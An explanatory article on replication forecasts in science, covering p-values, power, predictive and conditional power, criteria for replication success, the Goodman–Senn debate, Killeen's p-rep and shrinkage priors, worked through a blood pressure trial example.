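# Predicting whether a scientific finding will replicate

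## What a replication forecast predicts

A replication is a new study that uses new data to answer the same question as an earlier study. A replication forecast is the probability that the new study will agree with the earlier one. The forecaster estimates this probability from the original result and what is known about similar studies.

Interest in such forecasts grew as replications produced disappointing results. In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) recall the best-known case. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated one hundred published psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats. A funder that can afford to repeat only five of fifty findings would like to know beforehand which ones are unlikely to replicate, and so would a drug company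 about to base a trial on another laboratory's result.

The main difficulty is defining when two results agree. In 2019, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined replicability as consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. That definition leaves open what counts as "consistent", and forecasters need a more precise criterion to assign a probability.

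### A blood pressure study

Suppose 100 patients each take a treatment for some weeks and a placebo for some weeks, and their blood pressure is on average 2.5 mmHg lower on the treatment. That figure is the estimate. The true effect, which researchers can never observe, is the average reduction they would find if they could run the same trial on an unlimited number of such patients.

Patients' responses in this example have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Dividing that by the square root of the number of patients gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true effect due to random sampling. The standard error is 10/√100 = 1 mmHg with 100 patients and would be 0.5 mmHg with 400. About 95% of studies produce an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true effect.

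The z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, so z = 2.5 (physicists call this 2.5 sigma). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. For z = 2.5, the two-sided p-value, which counts rises in blood pressure as well as falls, is 0.012. The one-sided p-value is half that, 0.006. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the two-sided p-value is at most 0.05, which means z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96.

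Power is the probability that a study reaches significance for a given true effect. A trial with 100 patients has power of about 17% if the treatment truly lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg, 52% if by 2 mmHg and 98% if by 4 mmHg. If we knew the true effect, we could use the replication's power as the forecast.

Nobody knows the true effect, so the forecaster needs a probability distribution over its possible values. This distribution is called the prior before the study's data come in and the posterior afterwards. A flat prior gives equal weight to every effect size. With a flat prior, the posterior for the blood pressure treatment's effect is a bell curve centred on 2.5 mmHg with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg.

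A different prior can give a very different posterior. An appendix to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) works through the case of a hypothesis that is either true or false. The odds after the study equal the odds before it multiplied by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are under the hypothesis than under "no effect". The Bayes factor is largest, at e^(z²/2), when the hypothesis is an effect of exactly the observed size. At this maximum, a one-sided p-value of 0.01 raises a hypothesis's chance of being true from 1% to about 13%, or from 50% to about 94%. For the blood pressure study the factor is about 23, which would raise the treatment's chance of working from 10% to 72%.

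The predictive distribution is the distribution of a future study's estimate given the data in hand. It is wider than the posterior because it includes the new study's sampling error as well as the uncertainty about the true effect, and the two variances add. For a repeat with another 100 patients under a flat prior, the predictive distribution is a bell curve centred on 2.5 mmHg with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 mmHg.

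### Three probabilities from one result

People who ask whether a finding is "real" may be asking any of three questions. Here, a fall in blood pressure counts as positive, the prior is still flat, and the repeat study has 100 patients and the same true effect.

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Is the true effect positive? | 99.4% |
| Will the new estimate be positive? | 96% |
| Will the new study be significant in the same direction? | 65% |

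The top figure is 1 minus the one-sided p-value. Llewelyn (2019) notes in *Replacing P-values with frequentist posterior probabilities of replication* that this equality is well established for uniform priors, under which the probability that the true effect is zero or lies on the other side of zero equals the one-sided p-value. The equality does not hold for other priors.

The chance that a new estimate will be positive is somewhat lower, since bad luck in the second sample can push it below zero even if the treatment works. The chance that it will be statistically significant is much lower still. To be significant, the new estimate has to reach 1.96 mmHg. The original exceeded that threshold by only 0.54 mmHg, and a new estimate typically differs from the original by 1.41 mmHg.

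Subtracting the p-value from 1 does not give the probability of replication, so a p-value of 0.012 does not mean a 98.8% chance. Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, calls this mistake the replication delusion and gives two counterexamples. The first is an experiment with 50% power that comes out significant at 0.05. An exact repeat has a 50% chance of significance if the effect exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't, and neither is close to 95%. The second is a die that shows two sixes in two throws. The p-value under a fair die is 1/36, or about 0.03, but no one would expect double sixes in 97% of future pairs of throws.

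Another objection, which needs no assumption about whether the effect exists, is that the original p-value contains no information about the size of the new study. Under the flat prior, a repeat of the blood pressure trial, which had a p-value of 0.012, has about a 13% chance of significance in the same direction with 10 patients and about a 99% chance with 10,000.

The mistake is common, even among academic psychologists. Pooling several surveys, Gigerenzer found it in 20% of psychologists who taught statistics or methodology, 39% of other academic psychologists and 66% of students, though nearly all the students had answered a parallel question about confidence intervals. Response rates were very low in some of the surveys that reported them. Still, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed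 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and often found the same mistake. In simulations in *The Heuristic Value of p in Inductive Statistical Inference* (2017), the chance of a successful replication was lower than both 1 minus the p-value and the estimated power. The paper's rule of thumb for a researcher with no other information is a chance of about two in three.

### What counts as success

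Significance is one possible criterion, and the choice matters a good deal.

The least demanding criterion is that the new estimate has the same sign as the original. It works with small replications and with results that lack usable numbers. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) could apply it even when the original paper gave only a representative image. They call it a low bar. Half of the pairs would agree in sign even if every original and every replication had measured pure noise. In their project, 80 of the 101 positive effects with numerical results met this criterion.

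Significance in the same direction is harder to achieve by luck and has long been the usual standard. In the same project, 42 of 97 positive effects met it. But a replication may fail it only because the new study was small. Amrhein and colleagues (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, point out that even if two studies of a true effect each have 80% power, only one of them will be significant in about a third of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Two identical estimates can also differ in significance if one study is more precise.

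A prediction interval compares the estimates themselves, so it does not depend on whether the new result passes the 0.05 threshold. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, compute the range of results that chance alone would produce in a repeat, given the original estimate and both sample sizes. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) explains that this amounts to a test of the difference, because a new estimate outside the 95% range differs from the original at the 5% significance level. For 100 new patients the range is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or −0.3 to 5.3 mmHg. This is wider than the original's 95% confidence interval, 0.5 to 4.5 mmHg, which allows for error in the original study only. Lytsy and colleagues cite simulations in which about 83.4% of new means fell inside an original 95% confidence interval.

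With those numbers, a replication that found no reduction at all would count as consistent with the original. This is a weakness of prediction intervals, because a less precise original study produces a wider interval and is harder to contradict.

None of these criteria tests whether the reduction is big enough to matter, which is what a doctor would ask first. Alongi and colleagues want replicability judged against a threshold of practical relevance, and they report the probability that the underlying effect exceeds it instead of a verdict of success or failure. A cruder method checks only whether the new estimate exceeds the threshold. Both methods require someone to choose the threshold and defend it, ideally before the new data arrive.

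Suppose two teams repeat the blood pressure trial, and doctors consider any reduction below 1 mmHg worthless. One team enrols 100 patients and finds a reduction of 1.8 mmHg (p = 0.07). The other enrols 2,500 and finds a reduction of 0.4 mmHg (p = 0.046).

| Criterion | 100 patients, 1.8 mmHg | 2,500 patients, 0.4 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Success | Success |
| Significant in the same direction | Failure | Success |
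| Inside the 95% prediction interval | Success (−0.3 to 5.3) | Failure (0.5 to 4.5) |
| Estimate above 1 mmHg | Success | Failure |

Judged by statistical significance, the large trial replicated the finding and the small one did not, but most doctors would probably say the reverse.

These four criteria are a small selection. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures in 49 large replication projects and nearly a hundred methodological papers. (By "reproducibility" they mean agreement between a study and its replications.) Of the 50 measures, 37 are formulas or statistical models, and the rest include graphs, surveys, betting markets among experts and software that scores a paper's text. Of the 49 projects, 35 compared effect sizes in some way, 32 used significance, and only eight used a single measure.

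Heyard and colleagues list the question each measure is used to answer, and they conclude that because the questions differ, no single measure is best. They did not test how well the measures perform. The choice of measure matters in practice, though. Alongi and colleagues note that thirteen measures applied to one set of studies gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Heyard and colleagues' review lists only six of the 50 measures as tools for prediction. One is the p interval, the range that should contain a repeat study's p-value with a set probability, usually 80%.

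### One finding or a whole field

"The probability of replication" has a second ambiguity, which the psychologist Jeff Miller set out in 2009 and the textbook chapter *Probability of Replication* summarizes. The phrase can mean the chance that one particular finding will replicate (the individual replication probability) or the average success rate when researchers repeat significant findings drawn from a whole field (the aggregate replication probability). In both cases, a replication succeeds if its result is significant in the same direction as the original.

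The aggregate rate depends on three quantities: the share π of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the studies, and the significance level α, usually 0.05. If originals and repeats have the same power, then

aggregate rate ≈ [π × power² + (1 − π) × α²/2] / [π × power + (1 − π) × α].

The denominator is the share of original studies that are significant, and the numerator is the share that are significant in the same direction in both the original and the replication. The α² is halved because a second false positive has an even chance of being in the opposite direction from the first.

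Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power, and 100 of them are true. The true ones yield 80 significant results and the 900 false ones yield 45, which gives journals 125 findings to publish. When the studies are repeated, about 64 of the 80 succeed again, and about 1 of the 45. The overall replication rate is 65 out of 125, or 52%. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses had been true, the rate would have been 75%, even if the researchers had worked no more carefully. The weak point of this calculation is π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which Miller considered hard to estimate from published research.

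Miller calculates the individual probability as the power of the repeat, assuming that the original estimate is exactly right. That gives 71% for the blood pressure trial. The 65% in the earlier table is lower because it allows for error in the 2.5 mmHg estimate. Across the confidence interval for that estimate, the repeat's chance of significance ranges from 8% (if the true effect is 0.54 mmHg) to 99% (if it is 4.46 mmHg).

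A funder who wants to estimate how many of fifty replications will succeed can use the field's aggregate replication rate. For a single paper, that rate is only a starting point, because it is the same for a finding that barely reached significance and for one in the same field with a p-value of 0.0001.

### How alike the two studies are

Every figure so far, apart from those for actual projects, assumes an exact replication. This is an idealised repeat in which the true effect and the method are the same and only the random sample differs. Laboratories can get close to this with effort, but they often fail. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments and completed 50. Original papers left out parts of the method, some authors did not share data or materials, and some experiments did not go as expected once under way.

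In an imperfect replication, the true effect may differ from the original's because the people, materials or procedure differ. A second hospital might enrol older patients for the blood pressure trial, or measure them at a different time of day. The textbook chapter models this by treating each study's true effect as a draw from a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is called the heterogeneity, and it is zero for an exact replication. When it is above zero, even a repeat with unlimited patients could fail to reproduce the original result without either team having made a mistake.

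Translation means carrying a finding to a different population, species, setting or use. Examples include giving the treatment to children, moving from rats to people, and moving from lowering blood pressure to preventing strokes. There is no sharp line between translation and imperfect replication, but replicators usually try to keep differences from the original study small, whereas translation introduces them deliberately.

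### What to write down first

Before calculating anything, a forecaster has to fix four things.

A forecast should first identify one specific claim, such as "the treatment lowers blood pressure more than placebo in adults with mild hypertension" rather than "the treatment works." Papers usually contain more than one claim that could be chosen. The 50 cancer experiments that Errington and colleagues completed contained 158 separate effects, and some replicated while others in the same experiment did not.

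A forecast also needs to specify the criterion for a successful replication, including its cut-off, before the results are in. Someone who chooses the criterion afterward has 50 measures to pick from and can probably find a favorable one.

The forecaster also needs the new study's sample size or, better, its expected standard error, because noisier measurements can cancel the benefit of extra patients. For the blood pressure finding, changing only this input raised the chance of a significant result from 13% to 99%.

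Finally, the forecaster specifies how the new study will differ from the original. A forecaster who lists no differences is assuming an exact replication. Alongi and colleagues borrow a checklist that describes any study by its units (here, patients), treatment, observations (how researchers measure the outcome), and setting. In the blood pressure example, the new trial might have patients ten years older, the same dose, an automatic cuff instead of a nurse, and a rural clinic.

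## Calculating the probability for an exact repeat

A short formula gives the chance that an exact replication will succeed, using only the original z-value and the size of the new study.

### Deriving the formula

Let b be the original estimate, s₁ its standard error, and s₂ the standard error of the new study's estimate. The derivation assumes that both estimates are normally distributed around the same true effect and that the forecaster knows both standard errors.

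With a flat prior, the posterior for the true effect is a bell curve centred at b with standard deviation s₁.

The new study's sampling error is independent of that uncertainty and adds its own variance, so the predictive distribution is a bell curve with

mean = b, variance = s₁² + s₂².

Every replication probability is an area under this curve. Let Φ(x) stand for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.96) = 0.975. The new estimate has the same sign as the original if it lands above zero, and the chance of that is

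same-sign probability = Φ(b / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

To be significant in the same direction, the new estimate has to reach 1.96 of its own standard errors:

significant-replication probability = Φ((b − 1.96 s₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

If the two studies are the same size, s₁ and s₂ are equal and cancel, so the formulas become Φ(z/√2) and Φ((z − 1.96)/√2). Held (2017) derives the same-sign version this way in *p-Values for Credibility*.

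For the blood pressure trial, z/√2 is 1.77 and (z − 1.96)/√2 is 0.38, which give probabilities of 0.96 and 0.65. The probability that the true effect is positive is Φ(2.5) = 0.994, with no √2 because it involves no second sample.

| Original p-value | z | True effect has the estimated sign | Same sign again | Significant again | Significant again with four times the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
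| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.975 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.012 (blood pressure) | 2.50 | 0.994 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, report the same values for equal-sized repeats under a flat prior, though their data from clinical trials suggest that all of them are too high.

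In the "significant again" column, an original with p = 0.05 has a 50% chance of a significant repeat, because it sits exactly on the threshold. An original that just missed significance, with p = 0.10, has a 41% chance, only nine percentage points lower. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a same-sized repeat, the original needs a z-value of 3.15 (a p-value of about 0.0016). For a 90% chance, it needs a p-value of about 0.00016.

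### When the new study is larger or smaller

Let c be the size of the new study divided by the size of the original. If measurements are equally noisy in both, the new standard error is s₁/√c, and the chance of a significant replication becomes

Φ((√c × z − 1.96) / √(1 + c)).

Micheloud and Held (2021), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, call this the predictive power. They compare it with the conditional power, Φ(√c × z − 1.96), which researchers get by treating the original estimate as the true effect in an ordinary power calculation. The predictive power formula differs only in dividing by √(1 + c), which accounts for the uncertainty about the original estimate.

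| Patients in the new blood pressure trial | Predictive power | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 24% |
| 61 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 71% |
| 400 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 97.4% | over 99.99% |
| Unlimited | 99.4% | 100% |

Both kinds of power equal 50% when c is (1.96/z)², the size at which an estimate of exactly 2.5 mmHg would be just significant. At any other c, the predictive power is closer to 50% than the conditional power is. Most researchers plan for a high chance of success, so in practice the conditional power is nearly always the higher of the two.

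The bottom row of the table shows a trial with unlimited patients, which would measure the true effect perfectly and could fail only if the treatment does nothing or raises blood pressure. Under the flat prior, the probability of that is 0.6%, half the original two-sided p-value. Adding patients to the repeat cannot raise the forecast above 1 − p/2, because the remaining doubt is about the original finding.

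Researchers have usually planned replications using conditional power. The Open Science Collaboration used it to choose the sample sizes for its hundred psychology studies. In *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies*, Pawel, Consonni and Held (2022) argue that this calculation is right only if the original study had no sampling error, or if the researcher already held a prior concentrated on the exact value that the study then produced. They call the approach unnatural, which seems fair because it amounts to shrinking the original's standard error after the fact or choosing the prior by looking at the data.

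### Choosing a sample size

The textbook formula for the number of patients is

n = ((1.96 + q) × standard deviation / estimate)²,

where q is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. For the blood pressure trial and 80% power it gives (2.80 × 10 / 2.5)², or 126 patients. Pawel and colleagues derive a more general formula from the predictive distribution, and the textbook one is the special case with no uncertainty about the original estimate. In the terms used here, the planner looks for the smallest c for which √c × z − 1.96 is at least q × √(1 + c).

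| Target chance of a significant repeat | Patients if 2.5 mmHg is the true effect | Patients allowing for error in the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 126 | 183 |
| 90% | 169 | 351 |
| 95% | 208 | 699 |
| 99% | 294 | about 14,000 |

The number of patients needed rises steeply as the target probability nears its ceiling of 99.4%. The textbook formula does not reflect this. A team that wanted a 95% chance and enrolled 208 patients would have about an 82% chance, even if the flat prior were right.

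A repeat needs a larger sample when the original result is weaker. If the original p-value was 0.05, a team that wants an 80% chance of success needs about twice the original sample by the textbook formula and almost four times by the predictive one.

The difference matters even more once a replication is under way. Suppose a team plans for 351 patients and finds no average reduction in the first 100. If the true effect is assumed to equal the original estimate of 2.5 mmHg, the full trial still has a 95% chance of being significant, because that assumption stays fixed whatever the new patients show. The chance is 41% if the calculation combines the original estimate with the new data and accounts for the uncertainty in each, and 11% if it uses the new data alone.

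Micheloud and Held applied these calculations to the Social Science Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten of the repeats continued collecting data after an interim look. In five of those ten, the interim estimate was in the opposite direction from the original. Conditional power was at least 87% for all ten, but eight ended without a significant result. The version that combines both studies gave at most about 3% for four of the five with reversed estimates, but 61% for the fifth, whose original p-value was 0.000008. If the project had stopped every repeat with less than a 30% chance of success based on the new data alone, it would have ended six of the eight failures early and neither of the two successes. Ten studies are not many to judge a stopping rule by, but conditional power clearly predicted these results poorly.

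Some teams plan to pool the original and new data instead of judging the repeat by itself. To be as strict as requiring two separate significant trials, Micheloud and Held require a pooled two-sided p-value of at most 0.00125. With 100 new patients, the blood pressure finding has about a 62% chance of meeting that criterion. However, an original finding with a p-value below 0.00125 already meets it without any new patients, so a replication may not be needed.

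### Goodman's 50% and Killeen's p-rep

The biostatistician Steven Goodman brought these numbers to medical researchers in a 1992 article in *Statistics in Medicine*. He took original p-values between 0.10 and 0.001 and calculated the chance that a second study with equal power would be significant at 0.05. His best-known figure is a 50% chance when the original p-value is 0.05. He argued that the calculation also showed, without requiring readers to adopt Bayesian statistics, that p-values overstate the evidence against "no effect".

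Thirteen years later the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed replacing the p-value with p-rep, which is the same-sign probability Φ(z/√2). Killeen disliked that, under a significance threshold, a repeat with p = 0.06 counts as a failure to replicate an original with p = 0.04. He hoped that using agreement in sign would avoid this. Replication Index's *P-REP (2005-2009)* (2017) points out that p-rep only moves the threshold to zero. Two small studies with estimates just above and just below zero also differ very little, but they count as a failure to replicate under p-rep's criterion.

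*Psychological Science* published Killeen's article in May 2005. Haig (2022), in *B. Haig on questionable editorial directives from Psychological Science (Guest Post)*, describes what followed. The editor, James Cutting, wrote in the same issue that the article "may change how all psychologists report their statistics" and told contributors to report p-rep rather than p-values. Within a few years, most of the journal's empirical articles did so. Critics then found mathematical errors in the article and objected that p-rep was not a replication probability, and the journal quietly dropped its recommendation.

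Haig faults the journal for endorsing the statistic before statisticians had examined it, and adds that none of the critical articles appeared there. The second criticism looks slightly too harsh, since the journal printed a short comment by Doros and Geier later in 2005 that showed how p-rep follows from a flat prior. Killeen had relied on that prior without stating it, and acknowledged it in a follow-up the same year.

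Because p-rep depends only on z, it is a p-value on another scale. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 always becomes a p-rep of 0.92. For example, *Seeing 'Where' through the Ears*, a 2008 study of people learning to locate objects by sound, used p-rep for all its analyses, describing it as a measure of replicability that would be especially useful in small samples, but also noted that values above 0.9 corresponded to significance at 0.05.

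In the most thorough test, *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication* (Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2009) fixed a true effect, simulated a million original studies of it, and compared the average p-rep with how often an original study and its repeat would actually agree in sign. The average p-rep was too high for small effects, too low for larger ones, and close to the actual rate only for very large ones. The blood pressure trial shows the same pattern. If the treatment did nothing, two trials would agree in sign half the time, but p-rep would average about 0.70. If it lowered blood pressure by 2 mmHg, they would agree 96% of the time, but p-rep would average about 0.88.

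Killeen had suggested that an assistant professor might stick to lines of research with p-rep above 0.8, while a tenured colleague could gamble on 0.6. Iverson and colleagues then simulated cautious and risk-taking strategies of this kind for choosing what to study, with 10 to 100 people per group, and measured the typical gap between p-rep and the true chance of agreement. It was 0.22 in the worst cases and 0.11 in the best. In one simulated experiment, the true chance was 0.73 and p-rep was 0.90.

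Iverson and colleagues blame the bias on the flat prior, which treats an effect of 50 standard deviations as just as likely as one of 0.5, though nobody believes that. Killeen and a colleague had defended the flat prior, arguing that it adds no information from outside the experiment. Iverson and colleagues reply that the scale is part of the experiment. People can't guess the number for a response time without knowing its unit, but if they are told that an effect is measured in standard deviations, they know it won't be 30.

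That reply is convincing. They also criticize p-rep's variability, but it is harder to blame Killeen for that. The simulations compare p-rep with a probability of replication that depends on the true effect, which nobody with a single study knows. Iverson and colleagues accept that a better prior would remove the bias but leave much of the scatter. They attribute the scatter to using agreement in sign, which is a yes-or-no outcome, but a forecast of significance calculated from one noisy estimate would also be variable.

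Replication Index makes a different and weaker criticism of p-rep, that dividing by √2 is unnecessary. The blog simulated repeats of one of Killeen's examples, an effect of half a standard deviation in a study of 20 people, and set the true effect equal to the original estimate. About 87% of the repeats had the same sign as the original, compared with a p-rep of 0.79. Conditional power will always predict the results of such a simulation better than p-rep, because the √2 accounts for uncertainty about the true effect and the simulation removed that uncertainty.

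Held later used the formula to test whether a significant result is "intrinsically credible", meaning that the data conflict with a sceptical prior centred at zero and just narrow enough to make the result non-significant. The p-value for this test is twice the chance that an exact repeat will point the other way. For the blood pressure trial it is 0.077, so the result fails at the 5% level. To pass, an original result needs an ordinary p-value below 0.0056, the point at which the same-sign probability reaches 97.5%.

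### Senn's reply to Goodman

The statistician Stephen Senn accepted Goodman's arithmetic but rejected most of what Goodman concluded from it. In *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (2002), a letter to the same journal, Senn granted that the 50% figure is useful in two ways. Anyone about to repeat a marginal trial can learn from it that the repeat may well fall short, and readers can learn not to overreact when two trials disagree.

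Senn objects to treating the figure as a measure of what the original trial showed. He argues that this would make sense only under four assumptions, and he finds it absurd that conclusions about a treatment should depend on them.

1. **Researchers are going to repeat the trial.** A trial is evidence about the treatment whether or not anyone plans another.
2. **They will repeat it only once.** A long series of trials of which half were significant would be convincing evidence that a treatment works. A 50% chance for each repeat is therefore compatible with near certainty about the treatment.
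3. **The repeat will be exactly the same size.** With 25 patients the blood pressure finding has a 26% chance of a significant repeat, and with 400 it has 91%. The evidence from the original 100 patients is the same in both cases.
4. **The original trial's meaning lies in how well it predicts the repeat.** Senn thinks that people draw conclusions mainly about the state of nature, such as whether a drug works, and only secondarily about future samples.

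The last assumption matters most. Someone who rejects it can still use the formulas to plan a trial or place a bet, and Senn derives them in his appendix for a repeat of any size. A funder deciding which findings to repeat is asking about a future sample. Senn's complaint applies to a reader who treats the 65% for the blood pressure trial as a measure of how strong the evidence is that the treatment works.

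Senn separates three questions that people tend to run together. Here they are for the blood pressure trial, with a repeat of the same size:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the new trial, taken alone, show a rise in blood pressure? | 3.9% |
| Will the two trials pooled show a rise? | 0.02% |
| Will the new p-value be at least as small as the original's, in the same direction? | 50% |

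Goodman's 50% is the answer to a question of the last kind, which Senn describes as being about repeating a probability, whereas the other two concern whether the finding holds up. The answer is 50% for any original p-value, even one in a million, because the predictive distribution is centred on the original result. Bayesian probabilities behave the same way, so a researcher who gave up p-values for this reason would gain nothing by switching to them. For example, someone who concludes from a flat prior that a treatment has a 5% chance of being harmful has a 50% chance of reaching a figure that low from a second trial alone.

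Senn argues that p-values don't overstate the evidence when they are interpreted according to their definition. If readers treat a p-value as the probability that a treatment doesn't work, whether it overstates the evidence depends on their prior. He imagines two Bayesians who both start with a 50% belief that a treatment is beneficial. If it isn't, the pessimist thinks it may be harmful, while the optimist thinks its effect is exactly zero. After a marginally positive trial, the pessimist can be 95% sure that the treatment works and the optimist 95% sure that it is useless. The optimist reaches this conclusion because a small positive result fits an effect of zero better than it fits most of the large benefits the optimist thought possible. The same p-value can therefore seem far too strong to one Bayesian and about right to another. Senn thinks the real problem is that a flat prior is rarely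 appropriate.

Senn argues that the 50% probability is desirable. A rational forecaster who expects to be more confident after the next trial should already be more confident. If a low p-value made another low p-value nearly certain, he says, pooling the two trials would nearly always strengthen the evidence, and an anticipated result would be almost as valuable as an actual one. He compares this to a doctor who writes that a result "failed to reach significance" because the trial was too small, as though more patients would certainly have strengthened the evidence.

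The principle is sound, but it doesn't make a high chance of stronger pooled evidence absurd. Under the flat prior, pooling the blood pressure finding with an equal-sized repeat already has an 85% chance of producing a p-value smaller than 0.012. Only the *average* probability that the treatment doesn't work has to stay the same. It stays at 0.6%, because the other 15% of outcomes weaken the evidence, some of them by a lot. Senn is right that the 50% figure is nothing to regret, but the simpler reason is that half of any bell curve lies on each side of its centre.

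In December 2025, the philosopher Deborah Mayo reposted much of Senn's letter on her blog, Error Statistics. In the post, *Modest replication probabilities of p-values*, she argues that people who accuse significance tests of exaggeration rely on ideas foreign to those tests. In the comments, she recalls another of Senn's comparisons, that no court would let a defence lawyer with one alibi witness claim to have two because a second could have been found.

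Huw Llewelyn replied that he agreed with Senn and had just posted a paper on the subject, which uses a different formula and gives a 28% chance of a significant repeat at p = 0.05 instead of 50%. He argued that replication is a good way to explain statistics to doctors because they already think in those terms. Mayo worried that explaining p-values this way would teach doctors to misread them, and said they would do better to learn the ideas the tests rest on. Llewelyn answered that the link is exact in one case, since the one-sided p-value equals the chance that an enormous repeat would point the other way. He also said that modest replication probabilities are to be expected and are no cause for concern.

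They agreed that a 50% chance of a significant repeat does not discredit a finding. They disagreed about whether teaching doctors a correct statement about future studies helps them understand a p-value or gets in the way. Llewelyn's equality still requires a flat prior, and giving the p-value a more intuitive name makes that assumption easy to forget.

Another commenter, Henry Wyneken, pointed out that when the original p-value is 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the effect reaches zero, so the repeat might have too little power however many people it enrolled.

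### How much one study can tell

Jeff Miller made much the same point in 2009. He doubted that a single study could provide a useful estimate of its own chance of replicating. If the original result has p = 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from zero to 3.92 standard errors. An equal-sized repeat has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction if the true effect is at the bottom of that interval and a 97.5% chance if it is at the top, a range too wide to rule out much.

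Changing the criterion to agreement in sign doesn't make the forecast much more informative. For a study of 100 people with a p-value of 0.048, Replication Index calculates a similar interval for the probability that a repeat would find an effect in the same direction, and gets a range from 52% to 100%. Chance alone would produce agreement 50% of the time, so this interval also covers nearly the whole range from chance to certainty.

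The predictive formula deals with this by averaging over every possible true effect. It calculates the power of the repeat for each effect and weights the results by the posterior. At p = 0.05, with a flat prior and a repeat of the same size, every power between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The repeat is as likely to have a power below 10% as one between 45% and 55%. The forecast of 50% is the average of these equally likely powers.

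The average power is somewhat higher for the blood pressure trial, at 65%. There is a 50% chance that the repeat's true power lies between 45% and 89%, a 38% chance that it is above 80%, and a 29% chance that it is below 50%.

For a decision about a single repeat, only the average power matters, because the repeat will either succeed or fail. The average is also a better guide than Miller's 71%, which ignores the error in the original estimate. If the prior is right, 65% of findings with a forecast of 65% will replicate, even though some have a power of 30% and others 95%.

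The spread matters again when two teams repeat the same study. With a known power of 65%, the chance that both succeed is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. Under the flat prior it is 49%, and the chance that both fail is 20% instead of 12%. The two repeats share the same unknown true effect, so a success for one team makes a success for the other more likely. The effect is stronger at p = 0.05, where no successes, one success and two successes each have a chance of one in three. A forecaster who reports only "50%" leaves out this information, which a funder planning several repeats of one finding would want.

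Only more data or a better prior can narrow Miller's interval. Averaging cannot, because it adds no information about the true effect. The forecaster also still has to choose the weights. With a flat prior, the weights come entirely from the original estimate, so if chance inflated that estimate, the forecast will be too high.

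## Correcting for inflated estimates

Estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large. A forecaster can correct for this by using the results of similar studies as a prior.

### Why significant estimates are too large

Suppose the treatment truly lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg and many teams run the 100-patient trial. Their estimates average 1 mmHg, but only about one in six is significant, because a reduction must be at least 1.96 mmHg, nearly twice the true effect, to reach significance. The significant estimates average about 2.5 mmHg. If the treatment truly lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg, nearly every trial would be significant, and the significant estimates would average 4.05 mmHg. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse, and it is worst when power is low.

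Someone who sees only one trial can't tell whether chance raised its estimate. The best guess at the true effect depends on how common small effects are. Suppose 900 treatments lower blood pressure by 1 mmHg and 100 lower it by 4 mmHg. An estimate of 2.5 mmHg is equally far from both, so a weak treatment is as likely to produce it as a strong one. Nine out of ten treatments with an estimate near 2.5 mmHg are therefore weak, and the average true effect of all treatments with that estimate is 1.3 mmHg.

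A flat prior takes no account of how common small effects are.

### Building a prior from similar studies

The alternative is to use the distribution of true effects in the field as the prior. A forecaster can't observe true effects but can work out their spread from published z-values. Each z-value is the sum of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error, and sampling error with a variance of 1. The variances add, so if the z-values of comparable trials have a variance of 3, their signal-to-noise ratios have a variance of 2.

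Suppose that is the case for trials like the blood pressure study, and that the true effects follow a bell curve around zero. The standard error is 1 mmHg, so the prior has mean 0 and variance 2. Combining it with the data multiplies the original estimate by

k = prior variance / (prior variance + s₁²) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

The posterior mean falls from 2.5 to 1.67 mmHg. This is shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate towards zero because similar studies tend to overestimate. The posterior variance is k × s₁², or 0.67. Another 100 patients add a variance of 1, so the predictive distribution has a standard deviation of √1.67 = 1.29 mmHg, and

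same-sign probability = Φ(1.67 / 1.29) = 0.90,

significant-replication probability = Φ((1.67 − 1.96) / 1.29) = 0.41.

The second figure was 0.65 under the flat prior. With shrinkage it drops below one half because the predicted estimate lies below the significance threshold. For any original z-value and a replication of the same size, the chance of significance is Φ((k × z − 1.96) / √(1 + k)), and setting k to 1 gives the flat-prior formula. A replication now needs about 494 patients for an 80% chance of significance, compared with 183 under the flat prior and 126 by the textbook calculation.

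van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, built a prior of this kind from 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of evidence on medical treatments. They described the signal-to-noise ratios with a mixture of four bell curves, all with mean zero. The narrowest covers 32% of trials and has a standard deviation of 0.64. The widest covers 7% and has a standard deviation of 5.56.

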